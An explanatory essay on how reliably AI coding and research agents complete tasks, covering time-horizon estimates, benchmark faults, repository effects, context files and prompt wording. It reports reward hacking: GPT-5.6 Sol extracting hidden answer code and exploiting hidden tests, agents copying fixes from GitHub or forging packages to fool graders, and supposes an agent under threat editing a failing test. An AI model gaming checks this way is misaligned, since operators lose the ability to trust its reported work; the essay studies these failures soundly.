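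Agents also occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures strongly affect the fitted logistic curve. To measure the effect, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had only improved, because the curve was steeper without those failures.

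### A constant chance of failure

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The hazard rate is constant, as in radioactive decay, so the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

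This pattern could arise if tasks consist of many steps that must all go right. An agent with an 89% chance of completing each ten-minute step has about a 50% chance of completing six. This explanation also assumes that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, so this assumption may be less accurate for newer agents.

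With a constant hazard, the horizon for any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's curve gives 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

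A single half-life therefore describes Opus 4.5 poorly across the whole collection, though it might still hold within each task. Ord points out that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human work, and a mixture of half-lives doesn't behave like a single one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 194 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, even though every task has a constant hazard. As tasks get longer, the success rate drops quickly at first because of the hard tasks, then more slowly because the agent still succeeds at most of the easy ones.

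I think differences between tasks are the most likely reason for much of the gap, but METR's curve-fitting problems must account for some of it. Either way, an operator can't multiply a published 50% horizon by 0.32 and expect an 80% success rate on tasks of that length.

People don't follow the constant-hazard model either. In METR's data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half but was still above 20% at 12 hours. A constant hazard would put it under 1% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6% because it halves the chance of success each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) People may be better than agents at repairing their own mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same slower decline.

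### Horizons at the edge of the scale

Horizons have lengthened quickly since Opus 4.5. On the larger task collection that METR (2026) introduced in January, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

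The collection has too few long tasks to measure such agents. None is longer than 30 hours, and a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. Excluding the tasks that METR has published lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model did so well on a few machine-learning problems among them. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on those problems, and Anthropic said it hadn't.

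A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. This is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success in a way the task-giver did not intend.

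| What METR does with the cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The lowest figure is the most relevant to an operator, since an agent that copies the answer hasn't done the work. It may still understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no exploit. METR adds that the wording of the task and the harness's instructions can affect how often an agent cheats.

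In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian describe Mythos Preview as the last point on METR's time-horizon chart. No later model has a usable figure on this scale.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

METR reports that GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks near its 50% horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing any particular task in this range is therefore unlikely to be close to 50%, but an operator can't tell from the task's length whether it is one that GPT-5 always completes.

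Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 models. They grouped repeated runs by model and task. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the runs in about 60% of these groups should have all succeeded or all failed, but this happened in 83%. Something other than length, either in the task itself or in how well it suits the model, decides many outcomes before the run begins.

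They also estimate how hard each task is for AI systems from the successes and failures of every model that attempted it, and compare this difficulty with the task's length. The two agree well over the whole range, but difficulty hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

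Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that variation in difficulty makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. METR's own alternative curves mostly lengthen the 80% horizon, at most doubling it. Since competent analysts of the same data disagree about whether the 80% horizon is too long or too short, it is a poor basis for deciding what to delegate.

Task length is an even weaker guide outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models at the time perceived screens poorly. On video-understanding tasks, the time a human needed barely predicted a model's success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance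 programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should track the hours a job takes, and in METR's January note the author still doesn't know why it didn't.

### Task, model, pairing and chance

If length explains only part of the difference between tasks, an operator might instead look for the model that suits each task. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) test whether this works for software issues, which are reported bugs or requested changes in a repository. They distinguish three causes of failure. The issue may be too hard for most models, which calls for a human; the model may be weak in general, which calls for a stronger one; or a capable model may have had a bad run, which calls for another attempt.

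They begin with a hypothetical case in which each run succeeds or fails at random, with odds that depend only on the issue and the model. Model A succeeds on 70% of attempts at any issue and model B on 60%. With one attempt each, at least one of them solves 1 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 88%, of the issues, which is 18 percentage points more than A solves alone. This difference is called the oracle gap, because gaining those points would require an oracle that knew in advance which model would succeed. A is still the better choice for every issue, and two attempts by A would solve 91%, so the gap is not evidence that each model has its own strengths, even though it looks like it.

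In a second version, easy and hard issues are equally common, and a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy ones and 10% at hard ones. A score that records only whether an issue is hard has an AUROC of 0.90 over all the runs, although it can't distinguish between two runs of the same issue. Nine in ten failures happen on hard issues, where a second attempt works only 10% of the time. The score doesn't flag the failures on easy issues, where a second attempt works 90% of the time.

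Shi and Assunção also examine real results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each attempted every issue once in the same harness. The best model solved 76.8% of the issues and the seven together solved 86.8%, an oracle gap of 10 percentage points. When only one model in a pair solved an issue, it was the weaker one 24.6% of the time.

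Neither figure was evidence of specialisation. Shi and Assunção ran a simulation with the same issue difficulties and model abilities, but in which the models ranked in the same order on every issue. Chance alone produced gaps and upsets about as large as those they had observed. The same was true of a larger set of 23 models. Switching between the seven models could not have prevented 45% of the failures, which were on 64 issues that none of them solved.

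Choosing a model for each issue in advance gained almost nothing. Shi and Assunção trained a router, a program that reads the text of a new issue and picks the model most likely to solve it. It beat the best single model by 0.41 points (95% interval −1.83 to 2.85). Sending every failed issue to one fixed second model gained 6.91 points. That gain comes from the second attempt rather than from matching models to issues, and it requires someone to recognise every failure.

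One attempt per issue can't separate a hard issue from a bad run, so Shi and Assunção also ran a pilot analysis on repeated runs. For outcomes scored 1 or 0, the variation divides as follows:

total variation = average of p(1 − p) + variation in p

where p is a model's success rate on an issue. The first term is chance from run to run. The second covers everything that makes p differ: the issue, the model and the pairing of the two. In the imaginary world of easy and hard issues, the terms are 0.09 and 0.16, so chance accounts for 36% of the variation and the issue for 64%.

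The pilot ran each of two Llama models at least four times on each of 522 issues. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in results, differences between runs for 42%, and particular models suiting particular issues for 4.6%. Almost none of the variation came from one model being better overall, but that share depends on which models are compared. In the SWE-bench Verified data, differences in model ability explained 2.5% of the variation among seven fairly strong models and about 10% among the more varied set of 23.

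In the pilot, the models did specialise. Shi and Assunção split the runs in half and identified the issues where the weaker model had won in the first half. It won again in the second half in 44% of cases, against the 19% expected by chance. But there were only about 15 such issues among the 522. Even choosing a model for each issue based on its record on that issue gained just 0.09 points over always using the better model.

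The pilot's Llama models are much older and weaker than the agents companies use now, so the 53%, 42% and 4.6% figures may not hold for current agents. All the evidence comes from fixing software, mostly on one benchmark and in one harness. The router used only shallow features of the text. Some of what the pilot attributes to issue difficulty may be due to the repository. Shi and Assunção acknowledge that their simulation test might miss moderate specialisation.

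However, METR's newer data support the same conclusion. METR tried giving every model the same slope, so that models differ only in their overall level and a better model is better at every task length. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate slopes did, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. The clearest exception is Opus 4.6's success on machine-learning problems, including one that it solved on every attempt and Opus 4.5 always failed.

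An operator can usually rely on a general ranking to choose between models that do the same kind of work, because the model that is better on average is rarely the worse one for a particular issue. But the ranking is not enough to decide whether to delegate that issue at all, since even the best model has a high chance of solving some issues and almost no chance of solving others.

### Random errors in long runs

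Chance may matter more as runs get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a task with success rate p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The steady agent of the previous section has an error-incoherence of 0, because all its errors are systematic. The erratic agent, which has a 60% chance of success at every task, has an error-incoherence of 0.24/0.40, or 0.6.

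Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software issues and other tasks, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random. Harder tasks need more work, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each task by whether they took more or fewer steps than the median. The longer attempts were still clearly less consistent, although their average scores were about the same.

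This doesn't prove that extra steps cause random errors, since an agent may take more steps because it has already gone wrong. The models are from 2025, but newer ones won't necessarily avoid the problem. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

Averaging over repeated attempts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts at a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. Repeated attempts are much less practical when an agent emails customers or changes a live database, because nobody can restore the original conditions before each new attempt.

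### Messy and open-ended work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, an automatic test and few limits on resources, and they involve no other people or agents. The human times come from people new to the code, so a two-hour task is what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. METR calls the complications that such tasks leave out "messiness", and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their collection. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

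Research is an extreme case, because the agent also has to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

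The papers received scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. But the agents had done the engineering without help, except for one harness bug that the researchers had to patch. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

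The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but their judgement failed afterwards. They tested ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, rejected them too early and settled for weaker ideas. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after 5. Neither agent started over, even though their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

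The agents also managed the project badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one stopped seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. They forgot explicit instructions as the days passed, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

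Kirgis and colleagues then gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness. It found a real dataset, which Opus 4.8 had mostly failed to do. But it too ran inadequate experiments and produced nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to compare them with. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The harness also crashed and restarted the agent's session 14 times in one run and 5 in the other. Newer models may well do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. But the papers were so poor that even a more sympathetic reviewer would hardly have accepted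 them, and the harness is unlikely to explain the failures because the second model failed in similar ways.

The length of the task doesn't explain the result either. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app in a similar harness. An app is a large job, but it is much easier to tell whether it works. In the research project, the same errors of judgement recurred in different runs and with a different model, so another attempt would probably not have helped. An operator with a project like this would do better to choose the direction and decide whether to start again, and leave the experiments to the agent.

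## How results differ between codebases

Suppose two firms give the same agent the same complaint, that their billing program sometimes charges a customer twice. The agent may fix one program easily and fail on the other, because its chances also depend on the code around the bug. The agent has more files to search in a larger codebase. The build setup, meaning the software and settings the program needs to run, affects whether the agent can test its fix and how long each attempt takes.

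Test coverage, or how much of the program's behaviour the tests check, affects how strongly a pass indicates that the code works. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a new cache, which stores data the program will need again. The tests checked only the cache's error cases, so an agent could pass with a cache that never stored anything.

Codebases also have conventions, such as whether customer numbers are integers or text, and unwritten rules, such as never changing the invoice code in the last week of the month. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, cite a study that observed 19 developers working with an agent and found that the main barrier to using it well was its lack of this kind of knowledge. Results also depend on training, since a model may have learned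 from a public codebase but a firm's private billing program is probably new to it.

### How much varies between repositories

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated how much what happens to an agent's pull requests depends on the repository that receives them. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository. The repository's maintainers, a bot, or the developer who launched the agent can merge it into the code or close it without merging.

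The agents were OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Russo used public repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and at least ten agent pull requests, created between December 2024 and July 2025. The main measure is resolution latency, the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it.

In Russo's small example, the waits are 1, 2 and 4 hours for three pull requests in repository A, and 20, 40 and 80 hours for three in repository B. In each repository the longest wait is four times the shortest, but B's typical wait is twenty times A's. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the repositories accounts for about 88% of the variance in waits. If the longest wait in each repository were instead fifty times the shortest, that share would fall to about 47%, even though the typical waits had not changed.

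The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is this share:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between repositories and σ² is the variance among pull requests in the same repository. Russo estimated both with a multilevel model, which splits each wait into four parts:

log(1 + hours) = overall average + effect of known attributes + repository offset + remainder

A repository's offset is how far its typical wait lies from the average after the model adjusts for the known attributes. These include the size of the change, the kind of task, the agent, and the repository's popularity and programming language. τ² is the variance of the offsets, and σ² is the variance of the remainders.

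For agent pull requests, the share of variation in waiting time that lay between repositories (the ICC) was 0.50 with no attributes in the model. With attributes included, it was 0.39 of the remaining variation across 392 repositories (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52). Adding the size and age of the codebase to the model removed less than 1% of the variance between repositories, compared with 11.5% for merge conflicts, where a change clashes with other recent changes. Excluding one unusual repository lowered the ICC to 0.31.

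Human contributors also wait longer in some repositories than in others. Russo compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones in the same 280 repositories to see whether agents' waits vary more.

| Time to merge or close | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between repositories | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Variance within a repository | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.17 |
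| Typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average | 2.8 times longer | 2.2 times longer |

The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). For rejection, meaning closure without a merge, it was 2.39 times as large (1.71 to 3.47). Repositories also differed more in how often reviewers asked agents for changes, but not clearly more in the number of reviews or comments.

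Agent pull requests were also more likely to be merged without visible review. Of the resolved agent pull requests, 9.6% were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. The records don't show whether developers had checked the agent's work before opening these pull requests or nobody had looked at the changes at all.

### What waiting times can't establish

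How long a patch waits doesn't reliably show whether it is correct, since a maintainer may just have been away. Rejection is closer to what an operator cares about, but maintainers also reject correct patches that duplicate other work or that they don't want.

The study is observational, so it can't establish that the repositories caused the differences. People may give agents different kinds of work in different repositories. To check this, Russo repeated the comparison for the size of the pull request, which is set before review begins. The agents' ICC for size was 0.10 higher than the humans', nearly as large as the 0.13 gap for waiting time. I think this is the most serious doubt about the comparison with humans, since much of the difference may exist before a maintainer sees the code.

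The repository's effect is also hard to separate from the agent's, because 285 of the 392 repositories received pull requests from only one of the five agents. The estimate of 0.39 adjusts for which agent did the work, but the comparison with humans doesn't. In the 107 repositories with more than one agent, the ICC was only 0.21.

The 1.76 ratio also depends on how Russo measures time. It stayed between 1.47 and 1.84 in alternative analyses using logarithms or ranks. With plain hours, where a few very long waits dominate, the 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 3.75, which includes 1, or no difference.

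The records end in July 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. Robbes and colleagues warn that the traces agents leave on GitHub are incomplete and change quickly. Russo acknowledges that some "human" pull requests may contain undetected agent work. Private company code may also differ from popular public projects.

Russo suggests that firms could apply this finding by trying an agent in their own repository for a fixed period and comparing how long its pull requests wait with how long human ones do. Russo hypothesizes that this comparison would predict later reversals, rework and abandoned changes better than the agent's benchmark score, but nobody has tested this. A local trial seems like a good idea to me, but a firm running one could also record whether the patches work, which waiting time measures only indirectly.

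### Public code and private code

An operator with private code would like to know how much of a model's benchmark score comes from having seen the benchmark's repositories in training. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built a benchmark partly to address this problem. It has 1,865 tasks, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. The tasks form three sets:

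- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- 858 held-out tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, kept private as a future check on the public scores.
- 276 commercial tasks from 18 private repositories, bought from start-ups.

The open-source repositories have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. It protects the code less than keeping it secret would, because it relies on the companies being cautious.

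Agents do worse on the commercial set, but how much worse is unclear. Deng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. These comparisons may not be fair, because the *SWE-Bench Pro* page from Scale AI, which made the benchmark, lists GPT-5 at only 23.3% on the public tasks. The set-up probably changed between the two sets of public results, and the commercial scores may come from the older set-up.

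Scale AI's page also compares the same model on both sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on the commercial ones. With this many tasks, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about zero to 10 points, so chance could explain it. Morph, a software vendor, reports that Scale AI scored a newer model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. If those figures are right, the 95% interval for the drop is 3 to 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

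Even a clear drop wouldn't prove that training on public code raised the public scores. The commercial tasks come from different repositories and may be harder. Agents also generally succeeded more often on public tasks in Python and Go than on those in other languages, so a different mix of languages could produce a gap too.

There is more direct evidence that some models remember tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 public Python repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three other models about what they remembered. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled details of the original programmers' fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's text and fix from the task's identifier alone.

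Such memories can help a model pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a widely used web framework, and its hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced this setting. An agent working on a firm's private billing program has no memory of later versions to draw on.

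OpenAI found some signs of training on SWE-Bench Pro as well, but they were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Faulty tests and copied fixes

Many of the benchmark tasks were also faulty. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that weren't in the issue. The rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower, because these were tasks o3 had trouble with, but the faulty tasks in this group alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

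In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the public set of SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited that set in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best success rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

Scale AI and Reflection AI then produced a repaired version. Dan and colleagues removed 89 of the 731 public tasks and repaired 391 others.

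| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 |
| Tests required something the instructions left out | 141 |
| Tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details | 34 |
| Instructions gave away part of the solution or tests | 22 |
| Instructions contradicted the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

Not all of these 480 tasks were giving wrong results. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all of them. Engineers tested each repair to a flagged task's instructions by asking a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution to write the code from the new instructions alone.

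Some agents had also found the answers online. One leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of those once the testers blocked GitHub. Some of the drop could be chance, but Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark with a similar result. In that repair, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. When agents had no network access, some forged software packages that the old grading system would have accepted. The new version therefore applies each patch to a fresh copy of the repository before testing it.

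On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeds 99.4% of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, succeeds 87.2% of the time. An operator shouldn't expect the same rates on private code. Blocking the network stops an agent from downloading a fix, but the agent may still remember one. The engineers also added missing requirements to 119 of the remaining tasks, so the instructions on those tasks were more complete than a typical complaint about double charging.

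### Passing tests and being merged

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

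The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know who had written any of the patches they reviewed. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR counted a 68% merge rate as a score of 100%. An agent with a 34% merge rate would therefore score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the agents' merge scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Some broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

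The gap appeared in all three projects. It was 18 points in scikit-learn and 23 in Sphinx, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that tests miss things maintainers care about, but it doesn't show that they miss more in some repositories than in others.

METR gave the agents only one attempt, whereas in real projects they could revise their patches after a review, as human programmers do. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems, and newer models might do better. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier for the agents.

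The 68% figure also shows that a project's standards vary. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were over final details. At a firm with several reviewers, an agent's success rate may depend partly on who reads the patch.

### Whether context files help

Developers can describe a repository's structure, conventions and commands in a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so that an agent doesn't have to guess them. Many harnesses load this file automatically. More than half of the repositories that Russo checked for such files had one. Only 7 of 316 had a stated policy on contributions from agents, too few to tell whether policies make a difference.

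*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested context files on 17 tasks from three public Python repositories: pdm, firebase-admin-python and opshin. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which attempted 15 of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no context file, three times with the whole file in its instructions, and three times with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. This produced 288 valid runs.

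| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the instructions | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The success rates hardly differed, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement, and that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks.

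Khatri also examined four runs in which an agent nearly passed. In one firebase task, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after the login failed. In an opshin task, the agent built a whole new optimisation and introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked programming skill rather than knowledge of the repository. That fits these examples, but the context files were general guides to public projects. A file with facts that an agent can't work out from the code, such as the firm's rule about month-end invoices, might help more.

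One file, which warned that opshin's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did change how an agent worked. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the whole file and 1.7 times with the reference pages, and its working time fell by about a quarter. This result comes from only a few tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment.

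Khatri describes two earlier studies of context files. Lulla and colleagues found that the files reduced agents' running time and text output. Gloaguen and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on success and increased cost by more than 20%. These results don't show whether context files make patches more acceptable to maintainers. The files mostly contain conventions, which functional tests often don't check, so they could prevent the style problems that METR's reviewers objected to without raising the success rate.

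### Existing code or written rules

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied conventions by giving agents tasks with two correct solutions and recording which one each agent chose. In one task, an agent had to add a web address that returns an item from a to-do list. It could return the item's number as an integer (1) or as text ("1"), and the tests accepted both.

The researchers ran 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. They began with a small web application built for the study. When it contained no relevant examples, the agents all shared the same preferences and followed them in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing code did the opposite, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 trials.

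Agents mostly copied code that dealt with the same kind of data. When three files about to-do tasks used the less common style, agents adopted it in 96% of trials, compared with 4% when the three files were about projects. The choice of file could also matter more than the number of examples. With Sonnet 4.6, one example in the file that lists tasks changed the agent's choice in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in other files about tasks never did.

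Zhu and colleagues then ran 960 trials on four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. In each trial, an agent added a feature that had to report errors, either directly or through a central error handler. All 945 successful solutions that the researchers could classify reported errors the same way as the nearby code.

Agents followed nearby code less consistently when deciding whether to wrap a response in an outer "data" label. Where nearby code used the label, Sonnet 4.6 added it in every trial in two projects, in 9 of 30 trials in a third, and in none of 30 in the Go project, where GPT-6 Sol added it in all 30. How well an agent follows a convention can depend on both the agent and the codebase, even when the request is similar.

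Written rules changed agents' behavior more reliably than examples did. In the purpose-built application, where all the existing code used the opposite style, agents adopted the requested style and passed the tests in 59 of 60 trials when the instructions stated the rule and gave it priority over existing code. They did so in 38 of 60 trials when given an example but no rule, and in none when given no guidance. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the context file raised the number of successful trials from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

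This is compatible with Khatri's result, because Zhu and colleagues tested specific rules about choices the agents could easily carry out, while Khatri's tasks needed difficult programming that a general guide couldn't supply. Zhu's experiment covers only small choices between correct solutions, and it tested written rules in real projects on only one such choice. It also doesn't show how well agents follow a long list of rules or rules that conflict.

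If a firm's old billing code rounds money in a way the firm no longer wants, letting the agent follow the surrounding code is risky. A better example elsewhere in the repository may have little effect on what the agent writes. The firm should state the new rounding rule and say that it overrides the existing code, then check that the patch follows the rule, because the old tests may pass with either method.

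## How the wording of a prompt changes results and conduct

A firm that states its rounding rule in the prompt gives the agent a fact it can't reliably get from the old code. Wording can also affect the result when the facts stay the same. "Our program charges some customers twice" and "we keep double-billing people" describe the same fault, but an agent may fix it with one wording and fail with the other. "Fix the billing" doesn't identify the fault, so the agent may repair something else. "Fix the double charge by noon or we'll replace you" does identify it, but the deadline and threat might make the agent more likely to edit a failing test so that its patch seems to work.

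Paraphrasing a prompt can change whether the agent solves the task, leaving out details can change which task it attempts, and framing can change what it will or won't do. These effects are easy to confuse because rewriting one sentence can change its style, its content and the stakes it describes at once.

### Rewording the same request

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested reworded instructions on 20 short jobs in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One job was to book a customer the cheapest flight from London to Paris. A run counted as a success if the final records were correct, regardless of the steps the agent took. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording, an increase from 5 to 19 failures per 160 runs. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

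Paraphrasing may not explain the whole drop, because besides paraphrases, the heavier changes added irrelevant information and corrections partway through the task, which make a request harder to follow. The lighter changes swapped synonyms, altered date formats and reordered the requirements. Gupta reports that the steepest part of the drop came with these lighter changes, so small differences in wording did seem to matter.

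Twenty tasks is a small sample, and both models are long out of date. But the prompt scores in Rabanser and colleagues' study showed that newer models still succeed somewhat less often when the wording changes.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) separated style from content more carefully in *RealSWE*. They rewrote software issues in the casual style that developers use with coding agents, but kept the error messages, file paths and other technical details. The change in style had only small effects, which varied across the seven models tested. The informal tone of a prompt like "this crashes, fix it" therefore probably does little harm, and the missing information is likely to do more.

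### What users leave out

Developers' requests to agents usually contain much less detail than benchmark tasks do. Kim and colleagues examined the opening requests from 718 real coding sessions. In 88% of these requests, the developer described only the bug or the wanted feature, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse.

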